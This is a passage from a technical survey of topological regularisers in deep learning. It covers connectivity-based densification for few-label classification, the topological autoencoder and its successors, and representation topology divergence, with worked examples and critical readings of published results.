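The first term on the left is the probability that no point falls in the band. The other two remove the cases where all points lie in M or all lie outside. As the band empties, q falls towards p and the left-hand side grows, so the inequality sets a minimum for q.

With samples of 16 and a region that holds a tenth of the class, q must be at least about 0.23 when c = 0.9 and about 0.34 when c = 0.99. So if nearly all small samples are connected, much more of the class must lie just outside a region around known examples. Hofer and colleagues summarise this result as "mass attracts mass" and extend it to regions grown by several multiples of $\beta$.

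The benefit depends on two conditions that the penalty doesn't guarantee. The enlarged region must stay on the correct side of the decision boundary, or some of the probability concentrated there will be misclassified. The training images must also represent the class well enough for M to hold a reasonable share of it. With c = 0.9, the bound is vacuous if that share is below about 0.7 per cent. Hofer and colleagues state both conditions. The conditions matter most when labels are scarce, which is when the method is meant to help.

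The loss is also stricter than the theory requires. The proof needs merging distances below $\beta$, so a one-sided penalty on longer distances would be enough, but penalising shorter ones as well gave better results. The researchers had no formal explanation, but suspected that keeping the representations apart preserves some variation in the gradients, which may help early in training.

### Accuracy with a few hundred labels

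The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The comparison included penalties on the network's sensitivity to its input (the Jacobian penalty), on covariance between units (DeCov), and on the variance or covariance of the activations, computed over the whole batch or separately for each class. The table gives test errors in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

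| Training | MNIST, 250 labels | SVHN, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 29.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 6.2 | 33.1 | 39.7 | 29.8 |
| DeCov | 6.5 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 29.0 |
| Variance penalty | 6.1 | 28.2 | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Class-wise covariance penalty | 7.0 | 28.8 | 39.0 | 29.1 |
| Class-wise variance penalty | 6.2 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
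| Same-class sub-batches only | 7.1 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 28.9 |
| Sub-batches and topological penalty, best setting on test data | 5.6 | 22.5 | 36.5 | 28.5 |
| Sub-batches and topological penalty, $\beta$ cross-validated | 5.9 | 23.3 | 36.8 | 28.8 |

For every row except the last, Hofer and colleagues report the lowest test error that any hyperparameter setting achieved. This favours the competing methods, but the last row still has the lowest error. On SVHN, their method raises accuracy from 69.9 per cent with standard training to 76.7 per cent. However, they chose $\beta$ on a labelled validation set as large as the training set, so the method used twice as many labels as the column headings indicate.

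Comparing the results with the row for sub-batches alone separates the effect of the topological penalty from that of building the batches differently. On SVHN the penalty accounts for about 4 of the 7 points gained. On CIFAR-10 with 500 labels it accounts for 1.5 points, but the standard deviation for sub-batches alone is 3.0. With 1,000 labels its contribution falls to 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The penalty therefore seems to help substantially on SVHN and modestly in two other settings.

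It is harder to establish that mass concentration causes the improvement. Merging distances on test images did follow the target as it varied from 0.1 to 1.9, so the penalty affects unseen data. To look for concentration directly, the researchers drew balls around training representations in two CIFAR-10 networks and counted how many more test images fell inside when the balls grew by 1.4. Concentration was stronger in the network with 1,000 labels than in the one with 500. But both networks had the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much concentration a network without it would have. The penalty also improved accuracy least in the 1,000-label setting, where concentration was stronger.

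### Later tests of densification

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Topological Regularization for Representation Learning via Persistent Homology*, extended the approach from concentrating probability mass to separating it. They replaced the Vietoris-Rips filtration with a weighted one, in which a weight function affects the threshold at which each point enters, and combined three losses called birth, margin and length. The reported errors are 4.3 per cent on MNIST, 22.9 on SVHN, and 35.2 and 27.4 on CIFAR-10 with 500 and 1,000 labels. These improve on the cross-validated results above by 1.4 to 1.6 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by a negligible 0.4 on SVHN. The other entries in their comparison match those in the 2020 paper exactly, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from that paper and not from new runs.

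A test on language data gave a weaker result. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) wanted to combine the encoder of one network with the final layer of another without further training. Their method describes each representation by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, so that two networks can share a coordinate system. They added the densification loss when fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict star ratings, using 1 per cent of the Amazon Reviews dataset in English and French.

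Densifying the representations only before or only after the change of coordinates made performance worse. Densifying only beforehand probably hurt partly because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so two compact clusters in the same direction from the origin become indistinguishable. When the loss acted only on the new coordinates, the merging distances shrank there but stayed larger in the original representation. The researchers suspect that the network had found an arrangement of anchors that made the clusters look tight in the new coordinates. Evidently a network can satisfy a topological penalty at one layer without having the same property at the layer before it.

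Applying the loss at both places brought small gains after an extensive search for the weights. With an English final layer, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent for the English encoder and from 49.9 to 50.5 per cent for the French one. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.4 and 1.5 points. The mean absolute error of the predicted ratings fell for the English encoder and rose slightly for the French one. García-Castellanos and colleagues conclude that densification helps transfer between languages, but differences this small are weak support for that.

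*Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* (Wong, Lee and Yan, 2025) applies a related penalty outside classification. It also uses small samples, computing persistent homology on many of them, but does so to match two distributions of latent features.

### Preserving topology and separating classes

Densification is meant to change the shape of the data, whereas the topological autoencoder is meant to preserve it. Moor and colleagues warned that their loss might conflict with classification, because removing topological structure can increase the separation between classes. They suggested preserving only the scales of the data that don't impede this separation.

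A loss that preserves merging distances can limit how far apart an encoder places two classes. Suppose that the points at 0 and 3 belong to class A, and those at 1 and 7 to class B. All three edges of the minimum spanning tree join points of different classes, so the loss keeps members of A and B at distances of 1, 2 and 4. On a line, no single cut separates the classes in this order. In a plane, an encoder can bend the row of points so that a straight line separates A from B without changing the merging distances. The gap between the classes still cannot exceed 1, because the points at 0 and 1 must stay that far apart.

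A classifier needs to disentangle the classes, but it doesn't need to remove the loops or components within each one. For example, if one class forms a circle around another, no continuous and reversible deformation of the plane makes them linearly separable. Adding a third coordinate equal to the squared distance from the centre makes them separable without changing the topology of either class.

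Trained networks tend to remove topological features such as holes and separate components. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, followed the Betti numbers of each class through the layers of classifiers. A Betti number counts the components, loops or voids at a fixed scale. Their simulated datasets included nine discs that fill the holes of a larger plate, nine pairs of interlocked rings, and nine sets of nested spheres. They trained at least 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, until the networks made no training errors and almost no test errors. The Betti numbers fell sharply in every experiment, nearly always to those of a single piece without holes, even though the hidden layers, mostly 15 units wide, had enough room to separate two- or three-dimensional data without simplifying it.

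They repeated the measurement on networks trained on real data, including a ten-layer one that distinguishes the digit 0 from the other MNIST digits. The table gives the total number of components, loops and voids in the cloud of zeros, with distances counted as steps between nearest neighbours. Each of the three columns is for a different activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies.

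| Layer | ReLU | Leaky ReLU | Hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 525 | 525 | 525 |
| 2 | 106 | 182 | 356 |
| 4 | 13 | 38 | 233 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 156 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it can map a whole region to one point. The hyperbolic tangent is reversible in exact arithmetic, and Naitzat and colleagues attribute to this the fact that it simplifies topology more slowly than ReLU. They suggest that in practice it changes topology only through rounding errors. It may instead squeeze pieces together until they count as connected at the chosen scale, which does not require the topology to change in the strict sense.

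The counts above are for a threshold of 1.5 steps, and they depend heavily on that choice. At 2.5 steps the input has a complexity of only 6, and at 3.5 steps it is a single piece, so the network removes mostly fine structure. The tests on real data were also narrow, with only one width and one depth. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that Wheeler and colleagues contradicted these observations when they measured the layers with persistence landscapes, which summarise features over all scales instead of counting them at one.

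If Naitzat and colleagues are right about the general tendency, a well-trained network turns each class into one connected piece, which the densification penalty also encourages. This could explain why the penalty's benefit shrinks as labels increase, since the network may reach much the same arrangement without it. The experiments above don't test this explanation, which would require comparing merging distances in networks trained with and without the penalty as the number of labels grows.

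A densification loss can obscure useful structure within a class. If people write the digit 7 both with and without a crossbar, the two forms may produce two clusters, and the loss shrinks the gap between them. This does little harm to digit recognition, but someone studying handwriting would lose a useful distinction.

Representations can also lose structure when the training objective isn't classification. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) examines 100 objects, each seen from 72 angles of rotation, so that the views of each object form a loop in pixel space. After all distances were divided by their median, the longest-lived loop had a median persistence of 0.387 in the raw images and at most 0.196 in the encoders' representations, under both of the regularisers compared. A system that has to estimate the angle needs this loop, but a classifier doesn't, because an object's identity doesn't depend on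 the angle.

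## Topological autoencoders

Some uses of a representation need structure that a classifier can discard. In dimensionality reduction, for example, an autoencoder may compress its inputs to two latent dimensions for plotting, and the plot should show which groups of inputs lie close together. Moor and colleagues designed the topological autoencoder for this purpose. Its loss compares edge lengths in two minimum spanning trees, one through a batch of inputs and one through their latent codes.

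### Two trees and two terms

For a batch of m inputs, the program computes a matrix $A^X$ of the distances between inputs and a matrix $A^Z$ of the distances between their codes. It then finds the minimum spanning tree of each, which gives two persistence pairings, $\pi^X$ and $\pi^Z$, with m − 1 edges apiece. Both matrices number the points in the same way, so the program can look up any edge in either of them. For instance, $A^Z[\pi^X]$ lists the latent distances between the points that the input tree joins. The loss is $\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_{X \to Z} + \mathcal{L}_{Z \to X}$, with

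$$\mathcal{L}_{X \to Z} = \tfrac12 \left\| A^X[\pi^X] - A^Z[\pi^X] \right\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Z \to X} = \tfrac12 \left\| A^Z[\pi^Z] - A^X[\pi^Z] \right\|^2.$$

The first term compares the length of each input-tree edge in the input space with its length in the latent space, and the second does the same for the edges of the latent tree. Moor and colleagues divide the sum of the two terms by the batch size and add the result, with weight $\lambda$, to the reconstruction error.

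The input distances do not depend on the encoder, so training can only change the latent distances. If a selected edge has input length a and latent length d, the derivative of its contribution with respect to d is d − a. Unlike in the connectivity loss, each edge has its own target length, and the size of the gradient grows with the error.

### A triangle worked through

Suppose three inputs have the distances AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 2.5, and an encoder with one latent dimension places A at 0, B at 3 and C at 1.

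| Edge | Input distance | Latent distance | Trees that contain it | Contribution to the first term | Contribution to the second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 3 | Input | 2 | none |
| BC | 2 | 2 | Both | 0 | 0 |
| AC | 2.5 | 1 | Latent | none | 1.125 |

The loss is 3.125. Gradient descent shortens the latent distance AB and lengthens AC, while BC already has the right length and contributes nothing. The gradient with respect to the codes is −0.5 at A, 2 at B and −1.5 at C. A descent step of size 0.1 moves the codes to 0.05, 2.8 and 1.15, and the loss falls to about 2.63. The distance BC shrinks to 1.65 because the other two edges have moved its endpoints.

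### Why the loss uses both trees

Moor and colleagues considered two simpler losses, and both fail on the same triangle. The first compares only the persistence diagrams. It would be zero here, as with the two four-point clouds, because both trees have edges of length 1 and 2.

The other design would compare only the edges that the trees share. In the triangle this is BC, which is already correct, so the gradient would again be zero. Larger batches have much the same problem at the start of training, when the codes are close to random. Moor and colleagues state that random codes give one shared edge on average, whatever the batch size. Counting the pairs gives a slightly higher number. A random tree contains m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible edges, so it contains any particular edge with probability 2/m. The expected overlap with the input tree is therefore

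$$(m-1)\cdot\frac{2}{m} = 2 - \frac{2}{m},$$

or just under two edges. In practice the overlap may be somewhat larger, since even an untrained encoder tends to give very similar inputs similar codes. Still, in a batch of 28 a loss on shared edges would begin with about two useful distances, whereas the two trees together supply about 52 of the 378 pairs.

Each term also penalizes errors that the other does not. The following table shows four ways to place the same three inputs on a line.

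| Position of A, B, C | Edges of the latent tree | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 1 | AC, BC | 2 | 1.125 |
| 1, 0, 2 | AB, AC | 0 | 1.125 |
| 0, 4.5, 2.5 | AC, BC | 6.125 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 3 | AB, BC | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the edges of the input tree have the right lengths, but A and C are too close together, which only the second term penalises. In the third row, the edges of the latent tree have the right lengths, but A and B, the nearest pair of inputs, are 4.5 apart, which only the first term penalises.

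### What zero loss guarantees

Moor and colleagues warned that the two pairings or the two diagrams may differ even when the loss is zero, although they had not seen this happen. In *Topological Autoencoders++*, Clémot, Digne and Tierny (2025) proved that, for components, a loss of zero does make the pairings and diagrams identical, provided that all pairwise distances within each space are different.

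A short argument gives the result. Let $w_X(T)$ be the total length of a tree T measured with the input distances, and $w_Z(T)$ its total length measured with the latent distances. If the loss is zero, every edge of either tree has the same length in both spaces, so

$$w_X(\pi^X) = w_Z(\pi^X) \ge w_Z(\pi^Z) = w_X(\pi^Z) \ge w_X(\pi^X).$$

The equalities follow from the zero loss. The inequalities hold because $\pi^Z$ is the shortest tree in the latent space and $\pi^X$ is the shortest in the input space. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and the latent tree is also a shortest tree for the inputs. If all distances differ, only one such tree exists, so the two trees are the same. Each edge has the same length in both spaces, so the diagrams are the same too.

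When some distances are tied, a loss of zero still implies that the persistence diagrams agree, but the selected edges may differ between the two spaces. For example, if A, B and C form an equilateral triangle of side 1 in both spaces, the loss is zero even if the software selects AB and BC in one space and AB and AC in the other. The diagrams agree because all minimum spanning trees of a point cloud have the same list of edge lengths.

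Clémot and colleagues derived their result from a more general inequality that also covers losses above zero. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the diagrams is at most $2\mathcal{L}_t$, with the loss taken before division by the batch size. This distance resembles the bottleneck distance but combines the squared shifts of all matched features instead of taking the largest shift. A small loss therefore implies similar diagrams. The converse is false, because the first placement of the triangle has identical diagrams and a loss of 3.125.

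The loss can be zero even when the codes fail to preserve distances or loops. Codes at 0, 1 and 3 give zero loss, although the distance AC is 3 instead of 2.5. In a ring of 100 points with slightly uneven gaps, the minimum spanning tree contains every gap except the widest, so it is a chain that runs almost all the way round. An encoder can straighten this chain into a line while keeping each gap in it at its original length, which removes the loop but still gives zero loss. Moor and colleagues describe how to include loops, but used only components in their main experiments because including loops in preliminary ones had only increased the running time. Clémot and colleagues later showed that the direct extension to loops lacks the zero-loss guarantee.

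A two-dimensional latent space may also be too small for a loss of zero. Placing the codes on a line with the required gaps is enough to reproduce the diagram alone. Clémot and colleagues point out that any tree can be drawn in the plane, but the loss also requires points that the tree doesn't join to stay far enough apart. Suppose eight inputs lie at a distance of about 1 from a central input, in mutually perpendicular directions. The eight are about 1.41 from one another, so the tree joins each of them to the centre. In the plane, eight codes at distance 1 from a centre must include two that are at most about 0.77 apart. The latent tree then contains an edge of this length between codes whose inputs are about 1.41 apart, so the second term is positive.

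### Jumps and local minima

The topological autoencoder's loss can jump when two distances are tied, even though the merging distances change continuously there. Cheret, Létourneau and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders*, attribute the jump to small changes that swap one edge of the tree for another.

For the triangle above, suppose the codes lie in a plane with BC = 1 and AB = AC = 2. If A moves slightly towards B, the latent tree contains AB, whose input length is 1, and the loss is about 2. If A moves slightly towards C, the tree contains AC instead. The input length of AC is 2.5, which is closer to 2, so the loss is about 1.625. The loss jumps at the tie because AB and AC have the same latent length but different input lengths.

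Ordinary training steps are still well defined, but a jump violates the Lipschitz condition of the convergence theorem for stochastic subgradient descent, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for this loss.

Gradient descent can also stop at a poor arrangement of the codes. If we continue the first example on the line, with small steps and no other loss, the codes settle in the order A, C, B with gaps of 1.1 and 1.3, where the loss is 2.45. The order A, B, C allows a loss of zero, but to reach it B and C would have to pass through each other, and the loss rises as they approach. In a plane, C could move around B. Clémot and colleagues encountered bad local minima in their experiments with this loss and related ones, so they ran each method ten times from random starting weights and kept the best result.

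### Ten spheres inside a larger one

The best-known test of the method is a synthetic dataset called SPHERES. Moor and colleagues sampled points from eleven 100-dimensional spheres in a 101-dimensional space. Ten have radius 5, each shifted in a random direction, and the eleventh has radius 25 and encloses the others. Half of the points lie on the large sphere. The task is to map the points to two dimensions while preserving this arrangement.

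"Topological Autoencoders" compares the method with an ordinary autoencoder and four standard techniques. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. Isomap tries to preserve distances measured along a graph of neighbouring points. t-SNE and UMAP mainly try to keep close neighbours together. In the plots, only the topological autoencoder placed the ten small spheres inside the large one. t-SNE, for example, split the large sphere and spread its points around the small ones. In a preliminary run, a variational autoencoder, which maps each input to a probability distribution instead of a single code, also recovered the nesting once the topological term was added.

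The main numerical measure compares how crowded the data are around each point before and after compression. For a point x, the density estimate is

$$f_\sigma(x) = \sum_y \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,y)^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

with all distances rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how much the densities in the two spaces differ, and lower is better. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a neighbour's contribution falls to about 37 per cent at roughly a third of the largest distance, so the measure reflects fairly coarse structure. Trustworthiness and continuity score, in opposite directions, how well nearest neighbours in one space remain neighbours in the other, and higher is better.

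| Method on SPHERES | KL at scale 0.1 | Continuity | Trustworthiness | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.651 | 0.747 | 0.626 | 0.9610 |
| Isomap | 0.420 | 0.790 | 0.676 | not available |
| t-SNE | 0.527 | 0.773 | 0.679 | not available |
| UMAP | 0.613 | 0.752 | 0.635 | not available |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.746 | 0.607 | 0.588 | 0.8155 |
| Topological autoencoder | 0.326 | 0.822 | 0.658 | 0.8681 |

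The topological autoencoder has the best KL divergence and continuity, while t-SNE has the best trustworthiness. t-SNE cannot directly map new points, so it was scored on training data, whereas the other methods were scored on test data. Adding the topological term to the plain autoencoder improves all three measures of the latent space but raises the reconstruction error by about 6 per cent.

Moor and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters by the same KL divergence, on validation data, with 20 trials per method, so the KL column is a less independent test than the others. The topological autoencoder also had one more setting to tune than the plain one, the weight $\lambda$. Tuning is unlikely to explain its advantage on SPHERES, because the advantage is large and also appears in continuity, which was not used for tuning.

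The topological evidence is weaker. On samples of 500 test points, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the persistence diagrams of the inputs and the codes was 3.73 for the topological autoencoder, 6.5 per cent lower than the 3.99 for the plain one. The bottleneck distances were 0.152 and 0.154, a difference smaller than the standard deviation over ten repetitions. Moor and colleagues present these figures only as a sanity check.

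A loss based on components can recover an enclosure even though the cavity of a sphere is not a component, and the distances between points may explain why. Random points in 101 dimensions tend to lie at nearly fixed distances from one another. Here the centres of the small spheres lie about 10 from the origin, which gives the following typical distances before any rescaling.

| Pair of points | Typical distance |
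|---|---|
| Same small sphere | 7 |
| Two different small spheres | 16 |
| A small sphere and the large one | 27 |
| Both on the large sphere | 35 |

A point on the large sphere is usually closer to the small spheres than to the other points on its own sphere. In a batch of 28, the size used for the published plot, nearly every point on the large sphere therefore joins the tree through a point on a small sphere. The first term keeps the codes of these outer points well away from the inner codes. If two outer codes come close, the latent tree joins them, and the second term pushes them apart because their inputs are about 35 apart. Both effects favour outer codes that spread out around the inner ones, so the loss can produce a nested picture without measuring the cavity.

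### Three image datasets

Moor and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. All methods again had two latent dimensions. The autoencoders were larger than those used on SPHERES, with three hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units in the encoder and the reverse in the decoder.

| KL at scale 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
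|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.020 |
| t-SNE | 0.071 | 0.133 | 0.030 |
| UMAP | 0.065 | 0.146 | 0.026 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.035 |
| Topological autoencoder | 0.054 | 0.110 | 0.019 |

The topological autoencoder outperforms the plain autoencoder on every dataset. Its lead over the other methods is clear only on MNIST. PCA, a linear method with nothing to tune, is slightly better on Fashion-MNIST and almost equal on CIFAR-10.

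The scores for nearest neighbours reveal a trade-off between the two autoencoders.

| Measure | Autoencoder | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Plain | 0.968 | 0.913 | 0.851 |
| Continuity | Topological | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.927 |
| Trustworthiness | Plain | 0.974 | 0.937 | 0.864 |
| Trustworthiness | Topological | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.845 |
| Reconstruction error | Plain | 0.1020 | 0.1373 | 0.1403 |
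| Reconstruction error | Topological | 0.1207 | 0.1388 | 0.1398 |

Continuity rises and trustworthiness falls on all three datasets. Reconstruction error barely changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but rises by 18 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Moor and colleagues conclude that the topological term doesn't harm reconstruction, which understates its effect on Fashion-MNIST.

*Topological Autoencoders* argues that the classical measures miss important structure, since several of them favour t-SNE on SPHERES even though its plot loses the nesting of the spheres. This criticism is fair when the true arrangement is known. Nobody knows the correct two-dimensional arrangement for a set of photographs, so there is less reason in that case to discount the measures on which the topological autoencoder does worse.

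### Later comparisons

Later papers have reproduced the result on nested spheres, mostly while proposing a competing method. *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization* (2025) used eight small spheres instead of ten. Only its own method and the topological autoencoder separated the large sphere from the small ones, and its own method also kept the small spheres round and equal in size. *RTD-Lite* (2025) introduces a faster topological loss and reports that an autoencoder trained with it does slightly worse on SPHERES than the topological autoencoder.

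Cheret and colleagues challenge the idea that the nesting requires a topological loss. They trained an autoencoder to match all pairwise distances in a batch, without trees or persistent homology:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} \left( \|z_i - z_j\| - \|x_i - x_j\| \right)^2.$$

This method also placed the small spheres inside the large one, with a visible gap between them. The topological autoencoder left no gap, even after attempts to tune it, and sometimes failed to nest the spheres. The published picture comes from a single run with an untuned weight for each method, so the comparison of gaps is only illustrative. But the success of plain distance matching is consistent with the typical distances above, which are enough to place the small spheres in the middle.

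Cheret and colleagues also ran a broader comparison on fifteen datasets: five synthetic shapes, eight image collections and two sets of single-cell measurements. They gave all methods the same network architecture and two latent dimensions, chose settings by the KL divergence at scale 0.1 in 25 trials, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives each method's mean rank among the nine tested, where 1 would mean that the method was best on every dataset.

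| Property preserved | Topological autoencoder | Distance matching | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise distances (correlation) | 3.73 | 2.60 | 7.33 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.80 | 4.53 | 5.20 |
| Density at scale 0.1 | 5.20 | 2.13 | 7.60 |
| Diagrams of components | 5.80 | 5.27 | 3.87 |
| Diagrams of loops | 6.73 | 4.73 | 3.67 |

Distance matching has an advantage in this table, because its entry uses, for each dataset, whichever of six variants did best on the validation data. With the same variant used for every dataset, its rank for density falls to 4.33. Its lead in the first row also comes partly from its loss, which optimises almost exactly what the correlation measures.

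The topological autoencoder ranks first among the nine methods for nearest neighbours. This fits the structure of its loss, because a minimum spanning tree contains the edge from each point to its nearest neighbour. The loss therefore compares the distance between every point and its nearest neighbour in the batch, in both the input and latent spaces, whereas most terms in distance matching compare distant pairs. The topological autoencoder also ranks above the plain autoencoder for pairwise distances and density.

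The topological autoencoder ranks below the plain one on components, which is more troubling because the loss is meant to preserve them. However, a statistical test found no significant differences among the nine methods (p = 0.21). Two features of the comparison may have put the topological autoencoder at a disadvantage. The settings were chosen for density, which does not necessarily favour accurate diagrams. On the large image collections, the method trained on batches of at most 64 points, while the evaluation used samples of 500. Points in a larger sample lie closer together, so the evaluation depends on many short edges that seldom appear in the training batches.

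## Preserving loops and comparing whole representations

Photographs of one object from every side form a ring in pixel space, and the topological autoencoder can lose this ring in two ways. The encoder can cut it open into a straight chain, which gives zero loss, or twist it into a figure eight. At the crossing of the figure eight, codes from distant parts of the ring come close together, so the latent tree joins them and the loss pushes them apart. But the loss pushes only the few codes nearest the crossing and doesn't turn the rest of the ring over, so training can converge with the crossing still in place.

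### Why adding the loop edges is not enough

Clémot and colleagues found a six-point counterexample to the obvious remedy, which is to compare the edges that create and destroy loops as well as those in the spanning trees. The latent codes form a slightly deformed hexagon ABCDEF in the plane, with all sides of length 1. The inputs form the same hexagon, except that D is folded out of the plane by 60 degrees around the line through C and E. The fold changes the lengths of some diagonals but not others.

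| Diagonal | Length in the input | Length in the latent space |
|---|---|---|
| BF | 1.732 | 1.732 |
| CF | 1.819 | 1.819 |
| BD | 1.684 | 1.823 |
| DF | 1.465 | 1.623 |

In both spaces the loop is born at 1. In the input it fills at 1.732, when BF enters and completes the triangle BDF, which covers the hexagon together with the three triangles around it. In the latent space, BD is too long for this triangle to enter by then, and other triangles fill the loop at 1.819, when CF enters. The extended loss compares the lengths of the six sides and the diagonals BF and CF. Each length is the same in both spaces, so the loss is zero even though the loop fills at different thresholds.

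The death of a loop depends on a whole set of triangles, and the extended loss checks only the last edge to enter. The new method, TopoAE++, therefore compares all the edges of the triangles that fill the loop. The standard algorithm for persistent homology can assemble such a set, called a cascade, when it pairs a triangle with the loop that it destroys. Let C(X) contain the edges of the input's spanning tree and of all its cascades, and let K(Z) contain only the edges that create or destroy features among the latent codes. The loss, called cascade distortion, is

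$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \sum_{e \in C(X)} \big(d_X(e) - d_Z(e)\big)^2 + \sum_{e \in K(Z)} \big(d_X(e) - d_Z(e)\big)^2,$$

where $d_X(e)$ and $d_Z(e)$ are the lengths of edge e in the two spaces. For the hexagon, the first sum now includes BD and DF, and the loss is about 0.139² + 0.159² ≈ 0.045. The second sum pushes apart codes that form loops absent from the input.

Besides matching birth and death, this loss is meant to keep the filled-in region rigid, so an elongated ring should stay elongated. When only connected components are considered, it reduces to the original loss. Clémot and colleagues have neither proved that a small cascade distortion implies similar loop diagrams nor found a counterexample.

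### A faster computation in the plane

The program finds the input's cascades once but must recompute the features of the latent codes at every step. Clémot and colleagues sped up this recomputation for two-dimensional codes by replacing most of the algebra with plane geometry.

1. The program joins two points unless some third point is closer to both of them than they are to each other. This gives the relative neighbourhood graph, which contains the spanning tree. Its remaining edges are exactly those that create loops of positive persistence.
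2. The graph encloses polygons, one for each such loop.
3. For each polygon, the program looks for the triangulation whose longest edge is as short as possible. That edge destroys a loop. In the latent hexagon above it is CF.
4. Loops can be nested, so the program still has to match creating edges with destroying edges. It does this by running Kruskal's algorithm on a graph whose nodes are the polygons.

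On uniformly scattered points, this was about a hundred times faster than the best earlier program specialised for low dimensions. The geometry doesn't carry over easily to a three-dimensional latent space.

### Results on cyclic data

Clémot and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that each have one prominent loop: 72 photographs of a rubber duck on a turntable; 138 frames of a person running, each described by 62 joint angles; and 243 simulated cells at different stages of the cell cycle, each with 1,170 measurements. The table gives the 2-Wasserstein distance between the loop diagrams of the input and the two-dimensional codes. Lower distances are better, and the scales differ between columns.

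| Method | Rubber duck | Running | Cell cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 12 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| t-SNE | 13 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Topological autoencoder | 7.5 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| The same, with the diagram distance added to the loss | 0.091 | 9.4 | 640 |
| Direct extension to loops | 0.032 | 30 | 1,300 |
| TopoAE++ | 0.016 | 12 | 860 |

TopoAE++ improved on the direct extension by 48 per cent on average. It also trained in 2.4 to 6 seconds, compared with 5.9 to 26 seconds for the direct extension using Ripser, a standard program for persistent homology. TopoAE++ was faster because of its planar algorithm. When the direct extension used the same algorithm, it took almost the same time as TopoAE++. Each autoencoder score is the best of ten runs, so the table shows what a method can achieve with repeated attempts.

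Adding the diagram distance to the loss optimises the score directly, so it unsurprisingly gives the best score on two of the three datasets, but its plots are worse. On a twisted ellipse in three dimensions, the original loop crossed itself, and the method created another loop with the correct birth and death from points that did not form the original one.

A harder test used 500 points along the edges of a network of five nodes, each connected to all the others. Any drawing of this network in the plane has edges that cross, so no faithful projection exists. The method that optimises the diagram distance still scored 0.0022, compared with 0.080 for TopoAE++. The low score only means that the codes contain six loops of the right sizes.

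TopoAE++ preserves loops but makes distances less accurate. For the duck, the root-mean-square error in pairwise distances was 19, compared with 8.2 for the original topological autoencoder and 2.0 for multidimensional scaling, which minimises this type of error. Opening up a folded ring requires some distortion, so the error may be acceptable in a plot meant to show the ring, but distances across such a plot are not a reliable measure of distances in the original data.

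### The same diagram with the points permuted

A diagram doesn't record which input is where. Suppose one network represents inputs a, b, c and d by the numbers 0, 1, 5 and 6, and a second network swaps the numbers for b and c. Both representations have the same diagram.

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 1 |
| d | 6 | 6 |

The two clouds contain the same four numbers, so their diagrams are identical, with deaths at 1, 1 and 4. But the first network groups a with b and c with d, while the second groups a with c and b with d. If a and b are cats and c and d are dogs, only the first network separates the cats from the dogs.

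Both networks received the same inputs, so we know which points correspond. Representation topology divergence (RTD), which Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this correspondence. It combines the two distance matrices over the N inputs, $w$ and $\tilde w$, by taking the smaller of the two distances for each pair. At any distance threshold, the combined graph therefore contains every edge that appears in either representation's graph. RTD measures the range of thresholds over which the combined graph has connections or loops that one of the representations lacks.

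To turn this comparison into an ordinary barcode, the program builds a matrix for 2N points, two copies of each input:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & w_+^{\top} \\ w_+ & \min(w, \tilde w) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $w_+$ is w with the entries below its diagonal set to infinity. The zeros in the upper left connect the first copies to each other at threshold 0, and each second copy is also at distance 0 from its first copy. For example, if two inputs are 4 apart in w and 1 apart in $\tilde w$, their second copies connect at threshold 1, which closes a loop through the first copies. The loop fills at threshold 4, when the two inputs also connect in the first representation. The resulting bar runs from 1 to 4, the range of thresholds where the two representations disagree.

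The usual version adds up the lengths of the one-dimensional bars, swaps the two representations, and averages the totals:

$$\mathrm{RTD}(w, \tilde w) = \tfrac12 \Big( \sum_i \ell_i(w, \tilde w) + \sum_j \ell_j(\tilde w, w) \Big).$$

For the four inputs above, the first network joins its two groups at 4, but the combined graph joins them at 1 through two separate edges, from a to c and from b to d. Each edge contributes a bar from 1 to 4, so their total length is 6. The reverse comparison also gives 6, so RTD is 6 even though the diagrams are identical.

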